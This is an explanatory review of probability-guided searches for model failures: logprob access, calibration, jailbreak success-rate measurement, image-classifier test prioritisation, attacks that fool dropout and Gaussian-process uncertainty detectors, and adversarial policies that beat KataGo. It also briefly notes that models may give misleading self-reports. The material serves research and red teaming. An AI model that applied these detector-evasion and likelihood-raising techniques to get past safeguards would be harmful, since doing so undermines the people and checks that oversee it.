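# Using a target model's own probability estimates to steer searches for its failures

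## What a model's probabilities are and who can see them

A language model is a computer program that writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, adding one of those pieces, and repeating the process with the longer text. People can use these probabilities to search for a model's failures, meaning unwanted outputs such as dangerous instructions, false answers, or blunders in a game. The simplest way to search is to try many inputs and read the outputs. A guided search also reads the probabilities that the target model (the model under test) assigns along the way, and uses them to choose the next input that seems closer to a failure. The same approach applies to image classifiers, which assign a probability to each label, and to game programs that assign one to each move.

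Developers and outside testers deliberately search for a model's failures, a practice called red teaming. Much of it concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. An attacker and a tester can run the same search and differ only in how they use the results.

People often use a model's "beliefs" to mean at least three things: the probabilities from which it draws its words, its confidence that an answer is correct, and its forecast, in words, of how it would behave. All three can steer a search, but they are prone to different errors. The first can hardly be wrong about the model's behavior, because the model draws its words from those probabilities.

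### Token probabilities

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network computes one raw score per token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the formula for the probability of token i:

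$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low. The log-probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of the probability at T = 1.

The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

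$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01. Long replies have tiny probabilities even when every word is unsurprising. For example, 200 tokens at 0.9 each give about 7 in 10 billion. To compare replies of different lengths, researchers often take the n-th root of the product, where n is the number of tokens, which gives the geometric mean probability per token. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes this method.

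These probabilities are necessarily accurate about the model's own output, because the sampler draws from them. If the distribution for a given prompt puts 0.3 on "Sure" as the first token, about 30% of replies will start with "Sure". This holds only for that exact prompt and the decoding setting in use, because a lower temperature or a rule that discards unlikely tokens changes how often each token appears. The returned values also vary slightly between identical requests. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages. Other users' requests in the same batch, and differences between the machines that handle successive requests, slightly alter the results of the computation. A search that follows very small differences in probability would have to average over this noise.

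### Confidence and calibration

A token probability measures how likely a model is to write that token in a given context, which is different from how likely the text is to be true. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. It held each model's answers fixed and measured the average probability of their tokens after different preceding texts. The mean was .149 after the bare question and .732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer and also asked for a confidence figure. Both figures correctly describe the models' text predictions in those contexts, but they cannot both be the chance that an answer is right, because the answers and the number of correct ones were the same. Neither was a good estimate of that chance. The first was below the models' accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset,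 and the second was above it in all 20.

The standard for judging confidence is calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct, so that claims made at 80% are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, and then averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin B by its size:

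$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Say a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them at confidence 0.9 and 40 at confidence 0.6. It gets 45 of the first group right (75%) and 24 of the second (60%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and that a model can push it towards zero by giving every answer a confidence score equal to its overall accuracy. The second defect is more serious in a search for failures, because identical scores can't show which answers are most likely to be wrong. The search needs scores that put the answers in the right order, and the level of the scores hardly matters. AUROC measures this ordering. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than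 a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the AUROC of the token score rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt. The same model's token probabilities went from nearly useless to fairly useful for finding its wrong answers, depending on where the experimenters read them.

A tester can also ask the model how confident it is. Stated confidence ("I am 80% sure") needs no special access, and in Kim and Kang's tests its AUROC was .702, better than the token score in one context and worse in the other. But it may have little connection to the model's internal signals. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, found no significant correlation between stated confidence and the models' internal uncertainty, measured by token probability and by entropy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness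 Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in models' internal activations that tracks whether the answer is accurate and another that tracks the confidence the model then states. The two are almost at right angles (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap). This suggests that the models had usable information about their own accuracy but that their stated confidence mostly did not reflect it.

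A tester also can't look up how well calibrated a given model is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They also note that the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant tends to damage calibration, even when it improves accuracy.

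Self-prediction is even less directly tied to the sampler. A tester describes a situation and asks the model what it would do, for example whether it would refuse a certain request. The forecast is itself sampled text, produced after a different prompt, so it need not match what the model does when it receives the request. How well the two match varies. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) had four models forecast their own refusals and found calibration errors from .017 to .216. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's reports about its own uncertainty among the claims that can mislead people, either as a side effect of training or because misleading them serves some objective of the model. Token probabilities leave much less room for either, because a model that changed them would also change its behavior.

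### Low likelihood, high entropy and low confidence

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 6.6 bits when 100 tokens are equally likely. High entropy, low likelihood and low confidence are different signs of a model's "uncertainty", and simple invented cases show that they don't always occur together.

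- **Low likelihood, low entropy.** Asked for the capital of France, a model puts 0.999 on "Paris" and 0.0002 on "Lyon". The reply "Lyon" is very unlikely, yet the entropy at that position is close to zero. Likelihood belongs to one particular continuation.
- **High entropy, no doubt about correctness.** Asked for any whole number from 1 to 100, a model spreads its probability evenly. Entropy is high, and every one of the answers is right.
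- **Low confidence, low entropy.** Asked how sure it is about an obscure date, a model puts 0.98 on the token "30" and so reports 30%. It is close to certain about what it will write, and what it will write is that the date is probably wrong.

Likelihood, entropy and confidence suit different searches. Someone trying to elicit a particular harmful reply tracks its likelihood and changes the prompt to raise it. High entropy marks the places where a reply could go several ways, some of which may be bad. Low confidence points to factual mistakes, provided that confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A model can also produce a harmful reply with high likelihood, low entropy and full confidence, and a search for any kind of uncertainty will miss it.

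### Access

Which of these signals a tester can use depends on what the model's owner lets them see. The usual scale has three levels.

| Access | What the tester sees | Signals it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Finished outputs only | Stated confidence, self-prediction, frequencies counted over repeated samples |
| Gray-box | Output probabilities or scores as well | Token probabilities, approximate entropy |
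| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients as well | The exact probability of any reply, full entropy, the direction in which a change of input would move either |

Definitions of gray-box access vary slightly. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also include some internal activations and the ability to fine-tune a model (to train it further on one's own data). They argue that log-probabilities make evaluations more accurate because an evaluator can read a distribution directly instead of estimating it by sampling, as a black-box tester must. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties frequently have only black-box access, and even that is at the developer's discretion.

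Anyone can download an open-weight model and so have white-box access to it. For models that run on a company's servers, access to probabilities varies. Chauvin and colleagues checked OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from many providers, and found that 23% of the reachable endpoints returned log-probabilities, covering between 5 and 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* explains that log-probabilities are available for that model only when the user switches off its step-by-step reasoning, and that requesting them with reasoning on produces an error. Anthropic runs an interface for software written for OpenAI's models, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability field as always empty. Anthropic's newer models also reject any temperature below 1, which limits how much a tester can vary the sampling. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's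 reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform. But J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not return them, though the older 2.5 Flash does.

Companies have at least one good reason to withhold log-probabilities. Researchers have used them to work out a proprietary model's internal dimensions and to recover one of its layers. Charnock and colleagues list this among the security risks of gray-box access.

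Even interfaces that return log-probabilities return only some of them. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and only along the sequence the model generated. Entropy computed from 20 tokens out of tens of thousands is an approximation. A worse problem when searching for failures is that the first token of a rare harmful reply may well rank below twentieth, in which case the interface does not return its probability.

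### The cost of finding a rare reply

Suppose that, for some prompt, a model gives one particular harmful reply with probability p = 1 in 10,000 and refuses the rest of the time. The chance of seeing the harmful reply at least once in K independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a 95% chance, K has to be

$$K = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 29{,}956,$$

or roughly 30,000 samples. (Stopping at 10,000 leaves a 37% chance of having seen only refusals.) If the replies run to 200 tokens, that is some 6 million tokens to generate, one after another. Yet someone who already has the text of the harmful reply, and white-box access, can feed prompt and reply in together and get the answer from a single pass through the model, because the network computes its next-token probabilities at every position of a given text at once.

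So scoring takes tens of thousands of times less computation than sampling, but the difficulty is knowing what to score. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token replies. A harmful answer also has many wordings, and the probability of any one is only a lower bound on the harmful probability mass, which is the summed probability of all continuations that count as harmful. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) stress in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that a model can have a substantial harmful mass even when a sampled reply is a refusal. The prompt is also unknown, since a reply that is very rare after one prompt may be common after another. Methods that use the model's probabilities are mostly ways to choose which replies or prompts to examine. For example, importance sampling draws samples from a distribution in which failures are common, then reweights them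 to estimate how rare failures really are.

### Attack success rate and a fair baseline

Researchers mostly compare such methods by attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of target behaviors, for which an attack draws out the unwanted output. The judge that decides which outputs count can be a person, a simple text match or, most often now, another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how easily these rates can mislead.

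One problem with comparing attack methods is that they may get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier comparison in which a method called Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and a rival called GCG scored 0.31. Generation Exploitation drew 392 replies per request and counted a success if the best one passed, while GCG drew only one. With 392 tries, a request that works only 1% of the time succeeds at least once with probability 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 plain requests from a large jailbreak study and sampled 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. At least one reply passed the judge for 83% of the requests, compared with the 31% that the original study reported with one sample each. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study reached 88% on the same model, and most were below 60%. The figures are not strictly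 comparable, because the two teams used different judges and some of the "harmful" requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on adult dating apps. Still, repeated sampling is evidently a much stronger baseline than the single plain attempt often used in attack papers.

Judge errors are the other trouble. If the true success rate is α, the rate an evaluator will measure on average is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

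where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR the share of failed attempts that it wrongly accepts. When failures are rare, the second term swamps the first. With α at 1 in 10,000 and a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies, the measured rate is about 1%, a hundred times too high. A search method that happens to provoke strange, garbled replies can look successful simply because they confuse the judge.

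A high success rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities helped find failures. Each evaluation, whether of an image classifier, a Go program or a chatbot, should test whether using the probabilities finds more failures than a fair baseline with the same compute, and which failures it misses. A fair baseline has the same judge and the same number of tries, and the compute total has to include the passes through the model that a guided search uses to read probabilities or compute gradients. Missed failures need a separate check because the success rate doesn't measure them. For example, a search that raises the likelihood of one fixed reply can have a high success rate without finding any harmful replies that are worded differently.

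## Testing image classifiers on the inputs they are least sure of

Image classifiers are the simplest case of a guided search because they output a short list of probabilities and a failure is just a wrong label. The expensive part of testing them is determining the right label. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photographs, took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. A company with a classifier in daily use can collect new images much more cheaply than it can label them, so it has to choose which ones people should label.

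### Ordering images by their Gini score

*DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) proposes that people should start with the images whose probabilities are most spread out. The tester runs the classifier on every unlabeled image, computes a score from each list of probabilities, and has people check the images from the highest score down. For an image t and N possible labels, the score is

$$\xi(t) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{t,i}^2$$

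This score is the Gini impurity, an old statistical measure. It is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the classifier's distribution would differ. An output of (0.5, 0.5, 0) scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50, while an output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) scores 1 − 0.9606, or about 0.04. The score is highest when all labels are equally likely, reaching 0.9 for ten labels. Computing it requires only gray-box access.

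Feng and colleagues compared this order with orders based on neuron coverage. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where testers prefer a test that runs code no earlier test has run. The counterpart for a neural network is an image that activates neurons in ways that earlier images did not. To compare orders they used the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If the classifier gets k of n images wrong, and the i-th error is at position o_i in the list, then

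$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} o_i}{kn} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

They rescaled the result so that the worst possible order gets 0 and the best gets 1. The rescaled APFD equals AUROC, so a random order gets 0.5 on average.

On the MNIST handwritten digits, with a small network called LeNet-5, DeepGini scored 0.984 and the coverage-based orders scored between 0.023 and 0.658. DeepGini took less than half a second, while the slowest coverage method that finished took over nine hours. But most of the coverage scores were not far above chance and some were well below it, so the comparison with a random order is more informative.

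### Simpler scores do as well

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the work with new code and 32,200 trained models, so that they could separate real differences from the luck of a particular training run. They used three image datasets and one set of film reviews, which a classifier sorts into positive and negative. DeepGini again beat coverage everywhere. They then added some scores that are at least as simple, and these are the APFD figures on the ordinary test sets:

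| Order by | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.22% | 86.35% | 70.89% | 73.52% |
| 1 minus the top probability | 98.22% | 86.42% | 70.81% | 73.52% |
| Smallest gap between the top two | 98.21% | 86.28% | 70.55% | 73.52% |
| Entropy | 98.20% | 86.03% | 70.97% | 73.52% |
| Best of eight coverage orders | 56.89% | 50.48% | 50.36% | 60.09% |

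The four probability-based scores do not differ statistically significantly from one another. They could not have differed on the film reviews, which have only two labels. With two labels and a top probability p, the Gini score is 2p(1 − p), which depends only on p. The other three scores also depend only on p, so all four produce the same list. With ten labels the lists can differ, but evidently this hardly matters. The scores find errors because a classifier's top probability tends to be lower when it is wrong, and the Gini score's sum of squares adds no measurable benefit.

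This ordering reduces the labor of finding errors. On MNIST, the misclassified images were on average about 200th in a list of 10,000, whereas a random order would put them around 5,000th. The saving is smaller for harder tasks, though the CIFAR-10 figure understates it if Weiss and Tonella did not rescale their scores. That classifier gets about 31% of its images wrong, so even a perfect order, with every error at the front, would have an unscaled APFD of only about 85%.

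Weiss and Tonella also found a flaw in the original experiment. Feng and colleagues had enlarged some of their test sets with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. Many attack programs stop as soon as the wrong label has the highest probability, for instance 0.51 against 0.49, and DeepGini ranks such divided outputs first. Weiss and Tonella instead used images with realistic damage, such as noise and blur, and DeepGini scored 87.8% on the enlarged MNIST set, compared with over 98% in the original experiment.

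### Newer methods

A more recent example of the method is *MetaSel*, by Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025), who tested classifiers fine-tuned for a new setting, such as noisier pictures. MetaSel is a small extra network that predicts which images the fine-tuned classifier will get wrong. It uses the classifier's raw scores before and after fine-tuning, the differences between them, and a measure of how unfamiliar the image is to each version. The rationale is that when the two versions disagree about an image, fine-tuning has probably moved the boundary between labels nearby.

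Across 68 fine-tuned models, MetaSel found more errors than ten rival methods for the same number of labels. Its average gains were 28% to 56% of the gap between the rival's score and a perfect score. For example, if a rival finds 80 of a possible 100 errors and MetaSel finds 86, that counts as a gain of 30%.

DeepGini was the runner-up in only 3 of 92 comparisons, but in 58 others the runner-up was a method that used the Gini score in this experiment. Meta-model (43 cases) combines the score with the disagreement among separately trained copies of the classifier, and NNS (15 cases) averages the classifier's probabilities over similar images before computing the score. The score is therefore still useful, mainly as a component of other methods. It is also easier for an outside tester to use than MetaSel, which needs the raw scores of both versions and thousands of labeled images from the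 new setting.

All of these studies count errors, which Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) argue in *DeepGD* can be misleading. A list that starts with a hundred nearly identical misclassified images of the digit 4 would have an excellent APFD but might reveal only one defect. They grouped misclassified images by visual features and counted each group as one fault. Their method searches for a set of images that differ from each other and have a high average Gini score. It revealed up to 4 percentage points more of the faults than the next best method, a modest gain. Their objection applies to any search that targets the inputs the model is least sure of, since it may keep finding similar inputs.

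### Generating images with unusual uncertainty

Sorting can only find failures that are already in the pool. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, used uncertainty to create new images. They started by measuring existing ones in two ways:

- **Margin** is the gap between the two highest probabilities. A small margin means that the image is near the boundary between two labels.
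- **Dropout disagreement** comes from running the network 50 or 100 times with a random part of its neurons switched off each time (a technique called dropout). It is the share of runs whose label differs from that of the full network. This approximates a Bayesian treatment, in which the network's weights are themselves uncertain.

Ordinary and adversarial images differed widely in both margin and disagreement. For NIN, a network trained on CIFAR-10, ordinary images averaged a margin of 0.953 and a disagreement of 0.054, while images from C&W, a strong attack, averaged 0.013 and 0.777. Most of the images that earlier attacks and testing tools had produced followed this pattern. Other combinations were therefore nearly unexplored, including images that a classifier gets wrong with a large margin and little disagreement.

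Zhang and colleagues built a tool, KuK, to fill these gaps with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding. KuK makes 100 noisy copies of a correctly classified image. It scores each copy by how close it is to the desired pattern, lets high-scoring copies exchange pixels, adds more noise, and repeats this for up to 50 rounds. The scoring changes during the search for confident errors, which are the hardest pattern to produce. KuK first gives higher scores to copies with smaller margins, until the classifier mislabels one. It then gives higher scores to mislabeled copies with larger margins and, once the margin is above 0.7, to those with lower disagreement.

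KuK produced confident errors from 165 of 200 starting images for NIN, 93 for ResNet-20, 74 for MobileNet, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and one for LeNet-5 on MNIST. It could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, which is plainly visible if the scale is the usual 0 to 1, so many of the changes are probably easier to see than those people associate with adversarial examples.

They then tried the images on existing defenses and measured how often each defense handled an image correctly. On NIN, one detector flags an image if its label keeps changing when the network changes slightly. Its success rate was 97.5% on ordinary and standard adversarial images and 5.5% on KuK's. A detector that reads the network's raw scores fell from 94.4% to 25.5%. Three other defenses fell less, from between 90% and 94% to between 66% and 79%. (The introduction to the paper wrongly gives 97.5% and 5.5%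 as the rates at which unusual and ordinary images got past the detector.)

By the paper's own counts, NIN classifies 244 of the 615 unusual images correctly, and for those a failure of the defense is a false alarm, so these drops don't mean that 94.5% of attacks got past the detector. The two detectors that did worst also rely on quantities very close to margin and disagreement, which KuK had been manipulating. Zhang and colleagues report no run of the same genetic algorithm without the uncertainty scores, so it isn't clear how much those scores contributed to the result. Still, the experiment shows that uncertainty can steer a search towards confident errors as well as doubtful ones.

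### Natural errors at high confidence

If a classifier gives a wrong label a probability of 0.99, the image's Gini score is only about 0.02, so DeepGini ranks it at the end of the list with the thousands of images that the classifier labels correctly. Feng and colleagues admit that DeepGini misses some errors for this reason.

Testing only the images a classifier is least sure of can miss many of its errors, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Suppose such a classifier gives 1,000 images a top probability of 0.7 and another 9,000 a top probability of 0.99. It gets 300 of the less certain images wrong and 90 of the more certain ones. Testers who label the less certain images find an error in three out of ten. To find the other 90 errors, nearly a quarter of the total, they would have to label about 100 images per error, and most testers would have stopped by then.

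Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, point out that a classifier can be very confident about an image unlike anything in its training data, simply because the image is far from any boundary between labels. To find some of the resulting errors, their method, DuFP, compares the network's internal representation of a test image with those of the training images. It ranks an image highly if a rival label has strong support nearby, or if few training images with the predicted label are close. DuFP was the best of 24 methods in 14 of 18 test cases and second in the other four. It needs white-box access and the training data, so few outside testers could use it. It also wouldn't help find a misclassified image that looks like a typical member of the wrong class, since such an image is neither ambiguous nor atypical.

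The evidence for probability-guided testing is nonetheless strong for natural errors. It finds most of them much sooner than testing in random order does. It needs only the network's top probability for each image, which takes one pass through the network. It can't show that the network classifies the remaining unlabeled images correctly.

### Adversarial errors at high confidence

An attacker can put errors in that remainder on purpose. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors, one of which measures uncertainty with dropout. It runs the network L times (they used 30) and computes how much the outputs vary:

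$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\lVert F_r(x)\rVert^2 - \Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Bigr\rVert^2$$

Here F_r(x) is the list of probabilities from run r. U is zero if all the runs agree, and 0.5 if half of them output (1, 0) and half output (0, 1). The detector rejects any image with U above a threshold.

This worked well against attackers who didn't know about it, catching 75% of C&W images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and detector together. Their first attempt, which treated "adversarial" as an extra label to avoid, mostly failed, and the detector still caught 60%. For the second, they took several copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of neurons switched off, and altered the image until all the copies agreed on the wrong label, which left no variation to detect. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

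On MNIST, the attack had to make alterations nearly twice as large (a Euclidean distance of 3.68 between the images, against 2.05), which is close to what people notice. On CIFAR-10 the alterations were five times as large but still invisible. The attack uses white-box access, but on MNIST 90% of the altered images also fooled a second network that Carlini and Wagner had trained on different data. They still considered this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken".

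Dropout is a rough approximation to Bayesian uncertainty, so one might hope that a more thorough Bayesian method would resist. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, tested this with a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that computes its uncertainty directly. They looked for the smallest change δ to an input x that meets two conditions:

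$$\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95 \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \mathrm{uncertainty}(x)$$

The search succeeded for every input, although confidence in the wrong label often ended up just short of the target, at about 0.948. Requiring low uncertainty as well as high confidence made little difference to the size of the change.

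Grosse and colleagues then gave the same inputs to Bayesian neural networks, which the search had never used. On ordinary data, these networks were more confident when they were right. On the altered inputs, they often gave wrong answers with high confidence and low uncertainty, and were sometimes doubtful about right ones. The paper shows this reversal in histograms without giving a rate, and only on small two-class problems, such as telling a 3 from an 8 or spam from ordinary email. Still, the result shows that an attacker doesn't need access to the target's own uncertainty if a substitute model is uncertain about similar inputs.

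How useful uncertainty is for finding adversarial errors depends on the attacker's goal. Attacks that stop at the decision boundary are easy to detect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, margin separated ordinary images from such attacks with an AUROC above 96% in 15 of 16 combinations of network and attack. But an attacker can also optimize for confidence, which is itself a very effective search guided by the model's probabilities. A high probability is then no evidence that the label is right, and a tester who ranks images by uncertainty will look at the attacker's images last.

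### Language models

Part of this carries over to language models when they work as classifiers. The film-review classifier in Weiss and Tonella's study was a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) covers 17 models that others had fine-tuned to judge computer code. The models decide whether two fragments do the same thing, whether a fragment has a security hole, or what kinds of maintenance problem it contains. Labelling a fragment correctly can require a security analyst, so there is even more reason than with photographs to choose carefully which inputs to label.

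Uncertainty scores helped find failures early. Scores based on the models' internal representations were more reliable for estimating a model's overall accuracy from a small sample. But only some of the findings from image classifiers held up, and the results varied a lot between tasks and models. The models' accuracies ranged from 42% to 99%.

There is little evidence on models that write free text. Asgari and colleagues left out generated text and describe extending the methods to it as future work. This extension is difficult because a language model gives a new list of probabilities at every token, and scores made for a classifier's single list don't carry over directly to a whole reply. They mention a few earlier studies on language tasks such as judging sentiment, typically with one model and one task. Attackers can manipulate uncertainty in language models too, for example by planting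 web pages that distort a model's confidence or by making high entropy the aim of the attack.

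## Beating a Go program by simulating its own move choices

Unlike an image classifier, a Go program assigns probabilities to its own next moves, so an opponent with access to them can roughly predict its replies. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used this to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, with an opponent that loses to human amateurs.

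In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid of points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

### Move probabilities and win estimates

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs, which people often describe as two networks. The policy network assigns a probability to each possible next move, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

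KataGo can choose moves straight from the policy, but it plays much better if it searches first. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each addition to the tree is a visit. A visit starts at the current position x and repeatedly steps to the move c with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

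Here V̄(c) is the average win estimate over the positions already examined after move c, π(c) is the policy's probability for c, S is the number of positions examined in a branch, and α is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the policy favors but the search has hardly examined. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the reply that is worst for the searching player. After a set number of visits, the program usually plays the move it has examined most.

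KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself (self-play). From these games, its policy learned to match the moves that the search chose, and its value network learned to predict who won.

### Searching with the victim's replies

Ordinary tree search uses the searching program's own network to predict the opponent's replies. This makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is the same program. Wang and colleagues' adversary instead gets its predictions from the network of the victim, the program under attack. One visit works as follows:

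1. On its own turns, the adversary picks a move with the formula above, using its own policy and value networks.
2. On the victim's turns, it submits the position to the victim's network and draws a reply at random from the resulting move probabilities.
3. When the visit reaches a new position where the adversary is to move, the adversary's value network evaluates it, and the search updates its averages.

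Suppose a trap wins the game for the adversary if the victim replies with move A and loses it otherwise, and the victim's policy gives A a probability of 0.7. Ordinary search would soon find a good reply and reject the trap. The adversary's search values the trap at about 0.7 because it predicts what this victim will do. It uses only the victim's move probabilities, not the victim's estimate of its own chances of winning.

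Unlike in self-play, the adversary trains against a frozen copy of the victim and learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to exploit the victim rather than imitate it. Its network is much smaller than KataGo's and starts with random weights. At first it would lose every game against a full-strength KataGo, so it starts by playing early, weak versions and moves on to a stronger one when it wins often enough.

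The adversary has gray-box access, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position but can't read its weights. KataGo's weights are public, so Wang and colleagues chose this restriction. The same method could in principle work on a closed program that reveals its move probabilities.

Slightly earlier, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) put the opponent's policy inside the search. It points out that fixing one player's policy turns a two-player game into a single-player problem, which a program can learn to solve by trial and error. According to Wang and colleagues, this method won 90% of its games against a copy of the Go program AlphaZero that played without search, and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits per move.

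### Win rates and cost

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The attack depends on computer Go scoring rules, which count some stones that human players would agree to remove, but KataGo had trained under those rules. Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule against early passing, which stopped the attack completely, and trained a new adversary against the protected program.

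The new adversary found a cyclic attack, in which it captures a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed loop. It also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman beyond 128 visits, so the adversary was beating a program far stronger than any human. The last two rates are uncertain by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points because they come from only 50 games each. More search clearly helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits throughout.

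Training the cyclic adversary took compute equivalent to running one V100 graphics processor for about 2,223 days, including the compute used to run KataGo as its opponent. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later raised the estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to 10%.

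The adversary is not a good Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, even though its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than theirs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then won 14 of 15 against a strong KataGo bot without computer help. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, so a person could exploit the weakness without the gray-box access the researchers used to find it.

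The evidence on how much the victim's probabilities contributed is indirect. Simple scripted attacks, such as playing random moves near the edge of the board, did poorly once KataGo had even four visits, but they involve no learning and so are a weak baseline. A better test varied how accurately the search predicted the victim. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the pass adversary won 15.3% of games when its search sampled replies from KataGo's policy, and 87.8% when it ran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. The second method takes much more computation. In five games where the cyclic adversary had made a move that lost a winning position, it found the right move once it simulated enough of KataGo's search. Ten simulated visits were enough in two of these games, while the hardest required 100,000.

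### KataGo's estimate of its chances

In a typical cyclic attack, the adversary sets up a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a loop, and the adversary then surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group, as most amateurs would, but it plays elsewhere until the loop can't be saved.

For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The error was even clearer in 250 games against the pass attack. KataGo won only three (1.2%), although its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move before the game ended or a pass decided it. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one pass away from losing by 86.

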